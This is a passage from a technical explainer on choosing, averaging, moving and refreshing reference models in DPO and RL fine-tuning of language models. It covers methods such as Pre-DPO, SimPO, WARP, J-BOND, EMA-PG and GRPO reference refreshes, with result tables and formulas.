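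If the models are close together, averaging their weights roughly averages their log-probabilities, so the result resembles a geometric mixture. Because it is a single model, it takes no more memory during training than an ordinary reference and can generate text directly.

Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on helpfulness prompts and swapped 10% of the preference labels at random to imitate noisy data. GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with the SFT model's. The first round was the same for every method and gave a win rate of 56.8%.

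| Reference | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Simple average of all models | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Learned merge | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

With the last policy as the reference, performance fell in the third round. The win rate on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 59.7%, a small drop for a test of 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on the other fell by more than 6 points. The score in a length-controlled comparison with GPT-4.1-nano's own answers also fell, from 28.7% to 23.4%.

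The swapped labels are a more likely cause of this than ordinary overoptimization, because the policy's average score from the reward model that labeled the new pairs also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589 in the third round. Without swapped labels, iterative DPO improved in every round, from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9%, though the learned merge still did better, reaching 70.8%. When half of the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, both methods ended at about 50%.

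The merge may help partly because it keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. In the idealized calculation with a fixed reward, three rounds reach the optimum for $\beta/1.83$ with a simple average and for $\beta/3$ with the last policy as the reference. Fu and Xue didn't test a larger $\beta$ or keep the SFT model as the reference in every round, so their results don't show whether a simpler constraint would have worked as well.

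The gain is also smaller when compared with other methods. Stepwise DPO (sDPO), which splits a fixed dataset into parts and uses the model trained on one part as the reference for the next, reached 61.8%. rDPO, which corrects the loss for swapped labels, reached 65.9%. Fu and Xue also chose the strength of the even-spread term using the same win rate they report. At other strengths, the learned merge scored between 63.0% and 67.1%.

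### A stronger model as the reference

The reference doesn't have to come from the same training run. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on a fixed set of pairs, using either the model itself or a stronger one as the reference. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination.

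| Model trained | Score before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

The strongest reference model was not always the best. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4 on its own, but as a reference it helped Mistral-7B less than Mistral's own SFT model did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be similar to the policy. Mistral-7B did best with another model built on the same base, and Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. The evidence from Tulu-2 is weaker because its gain was under one point.

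With a stronger reference and a large β, the penalty makes training partly copy the stronger model, because the ideal policy is close to the reference. The best β for the matching references was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model was its own reference. Mistral-7B-Instruct itself scored 20.6, so the policy trained with it as the reference matched its score but didn't exceed it.

A good fixed reference is not enough, even when the pairs are fresh. Xu and colleagues used a policy that had already trained to convergence as the fixed reference for a new run, with fresh pairs at every step. The run still did worse than one whose reference followed the policy.

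### Training twice with a guiding reference

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates a better reference using only the SFT model and the preference pairs. It trains the SFT model on the pairs, then uses the result as the reference for a second run, which starts from the original SFT model and uses the same pairs.

In this set-up, the reference gives each pair a starting weight of $\sigma(\beta m)$ instead of 0.5, where $m$ is the log-ratio margin that the first run achieved on that pair. At β = 0.05, a pair with a margin of 20 starts at 0.73, and a pair with a margin of −20, on which the first run moved in the wrong direction, starts at 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model can learn and less to those that conflict with the rest, some of which may have wrong labels.

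On AlpacaEval 2, the second run raised the length-controlled score over DPO by 1.1 to 3.0 points across four models, with answers at most 4% longer. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct two passes of DPO scored lower than one (35.2 versus 36.3), while Pre-DPO scored 39.3.

The theoretical optimum barely moves in some of these runs. For Llama-3.2-3B-Base, the best settings were β = 0.005 in the first run and 0.05 in the second. If both runs converged, the result would match a single run at about 0.0045, so the benefit must come from the path of training, which fits the explanation based on weights. But 0.005 was the lowest β that Pan and colleagues tried, and it was the best setting for DPO on both Base models, so an even lower value might have given a stronger baseline.

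Another experiment split a dataset in half to test whether the guide has to be trained on the same pairs it is used with. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6, compared with 12.9 with a guide trained on the other half and 13.9 with a guide trained on the same half. On the second half, the three scores were 13.9, 13.8 and 14.1, so neither guide gave a clear gain. A guide seems to work best on pairs it was trained on, so a round with entirely new pairs would probably require training a new guide first.

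### Training without a reference

One can also drop the reference, which saves memory and removes the need to choose one. The simplest way is to delete it from the DPO loss and use $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the implicit reward. Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The entropy term discourages the policy from settling on a few answers, but it doesn't favor fluent text over nonsense.

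Mistral-7B trained with this loss scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3 when trained with DPO. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, against 359 for DPO and 205 for the SFT model. The policy had learned to make the token that ends an answer very unlikely. In this test, the reference helped keep answers at a reasonable length.

Practical reference-free losses add some other restraint. ORPO adds a term that keeps the preferred answers likely. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues (2024), divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, $|y|$, and asks for a minimum gap $\gamma$ between the two:

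$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The division by length prevents the runaway growth seen with the simpler loss. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's answers were about as long as DPO's or shorter for three of the four models, and 3% longer for the other. Its length-controlled scores depended on the data:

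| Model | Source of the answers | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | Existing dataset | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Existing dataset | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | The model itself | 36.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The model itself | 52.2 | 51.7 |

SimPO did better on the existing dataset, but its lead disappeared when the model wrote the answers itself, as it does in iterative training. Pan and colleagues point out that paired answers differed less in length in the self-written data, so there was less for SimPO's length correction to fix. The models also differed, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason.

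SimPO's loss has no reference to tie the policy to the starting model, and Pan and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of the model forgetting other abilities. SimPO can also be combined with DPO by using a SimPO model as the reference for a second run, which trains the SFT model with DPO. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Base's score from 13.1 to 18.1 and the other three models' scores by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

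## Using a moving average of the policy as the reference

Between rounds of preference data, training pauses and the developer can choose a new reference. An EMA anchor needs no pauses, because it follows the policy throughout a run. In online reinforcement learning, each step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them.
2. The policy and the anchor both assign probabilities to these answers, which gives the KL penalty.
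3. A gradient step changes the policy's weights.
4. The anchor takes in a small share of the policy's new weights. Some methods do this after every step, others after every ten.

The anchor replaces the fixed reference in memory, so it needs no extra copy of the model, but it does need a more precise number format, such as 32-bit. With a learning rate of one in a million, a weight of 0.02 moves by about 0.000001 per step. The 16-bit format common in training (bfloat16) can't represent changes much smaller than 0.0001 at that size, so rounding would erase most of the anchor's updates.

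Zhang and Ba compare the EMA anchor to the *target network* in deep Q-learning. A Q-network learns to predict how much reward will follow each possible action. Its training target is the immediate reward plus the reward predicted from the next situation. If the Q-network made that prediction itself, each update would also shift the target, so a slowly changing copy of the network makes it to keep the target steady.

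The comparison with Q-learning is limited, because moving the reference in preference training changes the final policy. If Q-learning converges, the network and its copy give the same values, and those values don't depend on how slowly the copy changed.

Similar anchors are also used outside language models. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses one to train programs that learn games by playing against themselves, and cites earlier work in which such anchors improved performance and stability.

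### The three stages of WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged rewarded policies", combines an EMA anchor with two kinds of model merging. The team at Google DeepMind developed it for RLHF with a reward model. Each iteration has three stages.

Two or more policies start from the same weights and train separately with REINFORCE. Each policy's anchor is an exponential moving average (EMA) of its own weights. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts. The EMA decay rate is 0.99 per step, and β is 0.1.

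**Merging the policies.** Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the weights at the start of the iteration, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that two runs made to them. WARP combines the changes by spherical interpolation, which for an equal merge simplifies to

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2\cos(\Omega/2)}$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two changes. A plain average would divide their sum by 2. Ramé and colleagues found angles close to 90°, at which the spherical merge is the plain average scaled up by 41%.

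The scaling matters because the two changes are at right angles, so their plain average is only 71% as far from the initial weights as either policy. The spherical merge keeps the full distance. If both runs moved the weights by the same amount in a direction that raises the reward, the plain average keeps that amount and the spherical merge increases it by 41%.

**Moving back towards the start.** The last stage keeps only a share $s$ of the merged change:

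$$\theta_{\text{next}} = (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + s\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

The usual share is 0.3, and the next iteration starts from the resulting model. This works because decreasing $s$ reduces the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies a similar idea to finished models by merging the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3.

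Like Elastic Reset, the third stage moves the policy's own weights back, but towards the iteration's initial weights rather than to an average of past weights.

### What the anchor contributes

To test the anchor without merging, Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts for up to 9,000 steps. They stopped any run whose KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200.

With the SFT model as the reference and no penalty, the policy reached that limit after about 1,000 steps. Its reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β = 0.1 and at about −0.46 with β = 0.01. The run with an EMA anchor and β = 0.1 had no such plateau and reached higher rewards, but it outperformed the fixed reference with β = 0.01 only at larger divergences from the starting model.

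Two explanations have been given for why a moving average of the policy helps as the reference. One is that the constraint loosens gradually, so the policy stays close to the SFT model at first and moves more freely later. The other is that averaged weights often predict better than the latest weights, in which case the penalty also pulls the policy towards a slightly better model.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Ramé and colleagues kept moving averages of the policies they trained with a fixed reference, and evaluated the averages. At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, the averages earned at least as much reward as the policies. This experiment is close to the test proposed earlier for Elastic Reset, but it used REINFORCE instead of PPO. The result suggests that keeping an average can give some of the benefit without changing the training.

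Halving the anchor's update rate or doubling β slowed training and slightly improved the reward at a given divergence, in line with the lag equation. The correct update rate for reproducing these runs is 0.01, which the appendix gives for all runs with an EMA anchor. One passage in the paper gives 0.1 instead.

The main weakness is that the reward model used to score the policies was the one they had trained against. Ramé and colleagues had no stronger model to serve as a gold reward model, and they acknowledge that theirs is accurate only near the SFT model, where the EMA anchor showed the least advantage.

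### What merging contributes

Merging improved the results further. Moving the merged model back towards the SFT model gave more reward at each level of divergence than the training runs had reached, and merging up to five policies worked better than merging two.

The policies had to come from separate runs. The gain was much smaller with a single policy moved back towards the start, and averaging four checkpoints from the same run didn't help. By contrast, Fu and Xue benefited from averaging the policies of successive rounds, but they used the average as a reference and had new preference data in each round.

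Spherical merges gave higher rewards with slightly more KL, while plain averages mainly reduced the KL. When Ramé and colleagues extended the plain averages further from the starting point, the two methods performed about equally at low KL, but spherical merges still did better at high KL.

They also compared the models' answers side by side with those of three open models. A rating of "much better" counts as 1.5 points, "better" as 1 and "slightly better" as 0.5, and the matching ratings for worse answers count as negative points.

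| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, fifth iteration | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| WARP, third iteration | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, first iteration | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| EMA anchor only | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The first full iteration scored 0.05 to 0.07 points higher than the anchor alone. Two more iterations added 0.03 to 0.05 points, after which the scores stopped rising. The comparison has no run with a fixed reference, so it doesn't show how much the anchor itself improved the answers.

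WARP also used far more training. Its three iterations, with two policies each, took 46,000 steps in total, against 9,000 for a single run of the default length. Some of the improvement may reflect longer answers. Answers grew longer as the policy moved away from the SFT model, and the third iteration's answers were longer than the first's even at the same KL. A length penalty shortened them considerably. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it gave more reward at the same KL than merging two similar policies.

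### Benchmark scores on Gemma

The KL divergence from the SFT model is only an indirect sign of lost abilities, so Ramé and colleagues tested the third-iteration model on six standard benchmarks and compared it with Gemma 7B 1.1.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
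| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

The WARP model scored higher on every test. It solved only about five more problems on HumanEval, but nearly 150 more on GSM8K, a gain far too large to be chance.

These scores show that the WARP model was capable, but not how much ability it had retained, because the comparison leaves out the SFT model from which training began. If that model had scored 70 on GSM8K, for example, the WARP model's 66.8 would be a loss. The table also has no row for the EMA anchor alone, so the results don't separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of merging.

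As the policy diverged further from the SFT model, its answers to the same prompt became more alike. A method that achieves more reward at a given divergence can limit this loss of variety, but an EMA anchor makes it easier for the policy to diverge further.

### The moving anchor in BOND

*Best-of-N sampling* draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It works well but multiplies the compute needed for every answer by $N$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to produce such answers with a single sample.

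Their practical version, J-BOND, uses the anchor in two ways. The anchor is the reference for the KL penalty, and it also supplies the answers that the policy has to beat:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Train the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. Give the policy's own answer a negative reward of −log 16 if it scored below both of the anchor's answers, and zero otherwise.
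4. Apply the KL penalty for moving away from the anchor.
5. Move the anchor's weights 2% of the way towards the policy's.

The policy therefore learns to match the better of two answers from a model that keeps improving. If each of those answers is already the better of two, the policy learns to match the best of four. If training fully reached this target in each round and then copied the policy into the anchor, ten rounds would give best-of-1,024 answers.

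Repeating best-of-two sampling with an updated reference each round loosens the constraint much faster than refreshing the reference with a fixed reward. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-$N$ sampling is the optimum of the usual RLHF objective with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, if the reward depends on how an answer ranks among the reference model's answers. Ten rounds of best-of-two sampling therefore reduce the effective $\beta$ from 1 to 1/1,023, while ten refreshes with a fixed reward would reduce it only to 1/10. The difference arises because each new reference produces better answers to rank against.

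Sessa and colleagues used Gemma 7B to compare the EMA anchor with one that copied the policy every 50 steps. The reward rose at the same rate in both runs, but the policy with the EMA anchor stayed much closer to the starting model. This is direct evidence for using a smooth average instead of periodic copies.

The two anchors, however, trailed the policy by different amounts. An average that moves by 2% per step trails it by about 49 steps, while a copy made every 50 steps trails it by about 25 on average. Copying every 100 steps would have been a closer match and might also have reduced the drift.

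In other experiments on Gemma 2B, a faster-moving anchor made the reward rise faster. A stronger KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but gave more reward at the same divergence. J-BOND also achieved a higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE with a fixed reference did at any of four values of β. In these runs, J-BOND's divergence from the starting model kept growing steadily, as expected when the anchor limits only how fast the policy moves.

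Google used J-BOND to train the released models Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B), and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 7B is the baseline in WARP's benchmark table, so both models in that comparison were trained with an EMA anchor. The anchor alone therefore can't explain WARP's higher scores.

Sessa and colleagues measured only reward and KL in their experiments on the anchor. For abilities outside training, they cite Gemma 7B 1.1's results against Mistral 7B on safety and instruction-following. Those results come from a finished model, so they don't isolate the anchor's effect.

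### EMA-PG on search and mathematics

Zhang and Ba applied the EMA anchor, previously used in preference training, to tasks with checkable answers. Their method, EMA-PG, modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. EMA-PG replaces GRPO's fixed reference with an EMA anchor and improves the estimate of the KL penalty.

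In the search experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to answer factual questions using a search engine. The scores below are averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| WARP | 10.6 |
| PPO | 30.3 |
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| GRPO with an EMA anchor | 34.8 |
| EMA anchor and more exact KL of the policy from the anchor | 36.4 |
| The same, plus a term that spreads probability | 42.5 |
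| EMA anchor and more exact KL of the anchor from the policy | 42.3 |

The anchor alone added 3.6 points. Training used questions from two of the seven sets, but the anchor also raised the average on the other five, from 29.3 to 32.5. The gains were uneven, with only 0.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The larger gain came from the KL estimate. GRPO normally estimates the KL penalty at each position from the one token the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba instead compute it exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one more sampled token. This estimate is less noisy, and storing 32 probabilities takes far less memory than storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

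The direction of the divergence also matters. A more exact KL of the policy from the anchor, the direction in the standard objective, raised the score only to 36.4, and it needed an extra term that keeps the policy's choices more varied by moving probability from the 32 most likely tokens to the others. The KL of the anchor from the policy reached 42.3 without this term. It penalizes the policy for giving low probability to text that is likely under the anchor, and it kept the choices more varied for most of training. The version with this KL also used half the learning rate, so the direction wasn't the only difference.

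In the mathematics experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 40,000 problems. The figures are the percentage of problems the model solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | EMA-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
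| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

EMA-PG scored higher on every test, by 2.5 points on average. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain on the 2024 exam amounts to between one and two problems. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the anchor. Zhang and Ba credit the anchor when they discuss the experiments, but they credit both changes in the abstract.

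The reported gains include Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt but makes its attempts more alike, which can lower Pass@16. The rise in both first-attempt accuracy and Pass@16 suggests that the EMA anchor preserved useful variety, at least in mathematics.

The preferred setting was a decay rate of 0.99 with an update every ten iterations. It also beat a fixed reference when combined with the better KL estimate. The moving average changes about ten times more slowly than WARP's because it is updated less often. After 500 iterations, the starting weights still make up 61% of it, so in a short run it acts partly like a fixed reference.

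Zhang and Ba also found that training collapsed without a KL penalty, even though the penalty they used had a β of only 0.001. The experiments cover search and mathematics but not conversation, writing or safety. They are evidence that an EMA anchor can help a policy learn a task and apply the skill to similar tests, but not that it protects unrelated abilities.

### Sequence-level and token-level KL

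WARP's score of 10.6 was far below that of ordinary GRPO. Zhang and Ba blame the way it applies the KL penalty.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. For the token at position $n$, let $\rho_n$ be the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, given the text so far. Let $\omega_n$ be the gradient of the token's log-probability under the policy. The gradients of the two penalties are

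$$\text{sequence-level: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \Big(\sum_{m\ge n}\rho_m\Big)\,\omega_n\Big], \qquad \text{token-level: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \rho_n\,\omega_n\Big]$$

The sequence-level penalty weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, while the token-level penalty uses only the token's own log-ratio. If a three-token answer has log-ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, the sequence-level weights are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0, and the token-level weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0.

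The sequence-level version is the true gradient of the KL divergence between whole answers. Unlike the token-level version, it can discourage a harmless-looking first word that tends to lead to strange text later. But it sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, and this sum becomes noisy in long answers. If the log-ratios varied independently, the sum over 1,000 tokens would have a standard deviation about 32 times that of a single log-ratio. Zhang and Ba argue that the sequence-level penalty doesn't help in reasoning and search, because these involve long texts and reliable rewards.

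The argument is plausible, but the WARP comparison is a weak test of it because WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty. For example, WARP uses REINFORCE. Zhang and Ba's description of the comparison mentions WARP's sequence-level KL and EMA anchor, but not its β or whether the run included merging.

Either could have had a large effect. WARP's usual β is 0.1, a hundred times that of EMA-PG. A 500-token answer with an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token has a total log-ratio of 10, so a β of 0.1 would give a penalty of 1, cancelling a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A β of 0.001 would subtract only 0.01. If the run included WARP's third stage with the usual share of 0.3, the policy would also have moved 70% of the way back to a model that scored 5.9. Moving back does much less harm when the starting model can already do the task, as Gemma could in conversation.

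A fair test would run GRPO twice with the same EMA anchor, once with each type of penalty, using a well-chosen β for each. The search results include no such comparison. The token-level penalty is the better-supported choice for long reasoning with checkable answers. Neither study compares the two penalties for training against a reward model, the setting for which Ramé and colleagues built WARP. In that setting, the reward model becomes unreliable as answers grow unusual, so penalizing the whole answer may be worth the extra noise.

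## Refreshing the reference in long reinforcement-learning runs

An EMA reference moves toward the policy gradually. Reinforcement-learning runs can also update the reference all at once, by copying the policy into it every few hundred steps or whenever progress stalls.

Refreshing the reference in PPO or GRPO takes only a small change to the training loop. Some teams also clear the optimizer state at each refresh. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares, and uses both to set the next step. Clearing these averages discards the momentum from before the refresh, which can change training even if the reference stays the same.

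Schedules for refreshing the reference vary. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath refreshed its reference whenever it retrained the reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 did so periodically. DeepSeekMath's rule makes sense if the new labels cover the policy's recent answers, because the region where the reward model is accurate then moves with the reference. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project on long training runs, refreshed when the reward stopped rising, while Ackermann and colleagues refreshed every 200 steps.

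### A collapse on Codeforces

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes everyone who wrote ProRL, describes a long run with refreshes in detail. The team used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 tasks with checkable answers, covering mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They set β very small, at 0.0001, and training took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

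Training consisted of eight successive runs. Validation scores began to fall near the end of the first, and when the team let it continue, the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. The team then replaced the reference model with a recent version of the policy, cleared the optimizer state and resumed training with the same settings, and validation scores started rising again.

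Later runs changed other settings besides the reference. Run 3 added instruction-following data and ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping. Runs 4 and 5 penalized answers that didn't end properly. Runs 6 and 7 sampled 32 answers per prompt instead of 16 and included two more refreshes with a cleared optimizer. The last run doubled the maximum length to about 16,000 tokens.

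Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the requested answer format, which the starting model often failed to use. These totals don't isolate the effect of the refreshes, because the data, rewards and sampling also changed.

The first refresh is better evidence, since the other training settings stayed the same. But the team cleared the optimizer at the same time, so either change could have caused the recovery. To separate their effects, one could continue training from the same checkpoint in four ways: with a refresh, with a cleared optimizer, with both and with neither. The team also chose when to intervene based on validation questions that overlapped with the final benchmarks, which may have slightly inflated the final scores.

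### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers instead remove the penalty, so they don't need a reference model. Huang and colleagues give DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two reasoning systems from 2025, as examples, and Ackermann and colleagues give the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3.

These systems usually keep PPO's clipping, which limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a token's probability relative to the policy that generated the current batch. Clipping doesn't measure distance from the starting model, and it doesn't guarantee that successive policies stay close.

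*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping a small penalty when training starts from a model that already reasons coherently. In its comparison, plain GRPO without a penalty soon produced less varied answers. Adding a penalty with a β of 0.0001 slowed this decline, but so did DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, which needs no reference. The final recipe used both the penalty and the looser limit.

Moonshot's Kimi models take another approach. Their loss has no separate KL term, but it compares the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with the policy that wrote the current batch, $\pi_t$:

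$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the answers to the prompt. With β = 1, an answer that scores 0.5 above average should become about 1.65 times as probable. A much larger increase raises the loss, so the formula limits each update roughly as a KL penalty would. Because $\pi_t$ changes with every batch, the reference does too. This explains why Huang and colleagues describe the method as having no explicit penalty, while Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that keep one.

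The case for removing the penalty is strongest when a program can check the answers. With a learned reward model, removing the penalty can waste most of the training, as the next experiments show.

### Refreshes compared with a tuned penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested GRPO with refreshes on the summarization task they used for TR-DPO. The gold reward model again judged the policy's summaries against reference summaries. They tuned β separately with and without refreshes. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with refreshes.

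| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, refreshed reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

Three of the four gains are large. The exception is Qwen 1.5B, which had the highest score with a fixed reference and so may have had less to gain. With refreshes, Pythia 1B beat the fixed-reference version of a model almost three times its size. TR-DPO's average gain in the same test was much smaller, at 0.3 points. However, the refreshed GRPO runs needed many more gradient steps.

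The second test used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1-nano labeled the preferences and also judged the final answers against reference answers. Training stopped early, based on the win rate on the training prompts.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
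| Refreshed reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here refreshing was no better than a tuned penalty. It was half a point ahead on the smallest model, half a point behind on the middle one and 3.6 points behind on the largest. Without any penalty, the two smaller models barely improved on their starting points.

The AlpacaFarm runs were short, which may have limited the benefit of refreshes. Training lasted at most 500 steps for the smallest and largest models and 1,000 for the middle one. At the usual interval of 200 steps, that allows at most two refreshes before the end of the shorter runs and four before the end of the longer one. On summarization, the interval test alone ran for 1,500 steps. The AlpacaFarm results are therefore better evidence about ordinary short runs than about long training.

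### When the penalty outweighs the reward

ProRL and *Scaling Up RL* justify refreshes with the "stale reference" argument given earlier for TR-DPO: the KL term comes to dominate the loss and slows learning until a refresh resets it to zero.

β is so small that this is hard to accept as a full explanation. At β = 0.0001, a reward gain of 1 offsets a KL divergence of up to 10,000 in the standard objective, so the penalty should hardly restrict the best possible policy.

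The KL estimate in GRPO's loss can still cause trouble on individual tokens. Let $u$ be a sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate for that token is

$$u - \log u - 1$$

Its gradient changes the token's log-probability with strength $\beta(u-1)$. If the policy has made a token more probable than it was under the reference, $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the downward pull is never stronger than $\beta$. If the token has become less probable, the upward pull grows with $u$ and has no limit. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the upward pull reaches 1 when the token is about 10,000 times as probable under the reference as under the policy.

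A strength of 1 is comparable to the push from the reward, because GRPO scales the rewards for each prompt to a standard deviation of 1. The policy rarely samples tokens that it has made so improbable, but when it does, the penalty can spike. A refresh would remove these spikes by setting $u$ to 1 for every token. This explanation fits the sudden rises in KL that the NVIDIA team observed before some refreshes, though the team didn't test whether individual tokens caused the rises.

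The penalty could also matter near a plateau, where the gradients from good and bad answers largely cancel and a small but steady pull toward the reference might be enough to stop progress. Testing this would require comparing the gradients of the reward and penalty terms. Comparing their values can mislead because GRPO's scaled rewards average zero for each prompt, so the reward term can be close to zero even when its gradient is large.

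Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty could replace refreshes. On summarization with Pythia 1B, no constant β they tried matched the refreshed run. They then kept the starting model as the reference and lowered the penalty coefficient in stages, from β to β/2, then β/3 and so on. If training reached the optimum in every stage, this schedule would give the same policies as refreshing.

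The falling β worked noticeably better than a constant one but not as well as refreshing the reference, so loosening the constraint seems to explain part of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from the penalty after a refresh keeping the policy near the good answers found in the previous stage, which a weaker penalty toward the starting model doesn't do.

This result comes from training against a reward model, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for the penalty's size in NVIDIA's runs.

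### Flatter optima and a more accurate reward model

Ackermann and colleagues propose another explanation. A policy is at a *flat optimum* if small changes to its weights barely reduce the reward, and at a sharp one if they can reduce it a lot. They argue that training for a long time between refreshes steers the policy away from sharp optima, where the reward model is often wrong.

To check this, they followed a summarization run with Pythia 1B and took three measurements:

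- the length of the gradient, which shows how steeply the objective changes;
- the largest loss of reward among 32 small random changes to the weights;
- the error of the training reward model on new answers from the policy, with the gold model providing the correct preferences.

After each refresh, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose fast. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the other two measurements fell with it. The next stage therefore began with a reward model that was more accurate on the policy's answers. Most of the improvement came after the reward had stopped rising, so refreshing as soon as the reward stalls would lose much of that improvement.

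Their theory links sharp peaks to mistakes in the reward model. Suppose that two answers are very similar and that true quality changes only gradually between similar answers. If the reward model scores them very differently, it must be wrong about the size of the gap. Let $P$ be the share of answer pairs that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have scores more than $K$ apart, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which true quality can change. For $K > L\delta$, the reward model's preference loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

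$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

For example, if 10% of all pairs differ by at most 0.5 in true quality but by more than 2 in score, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

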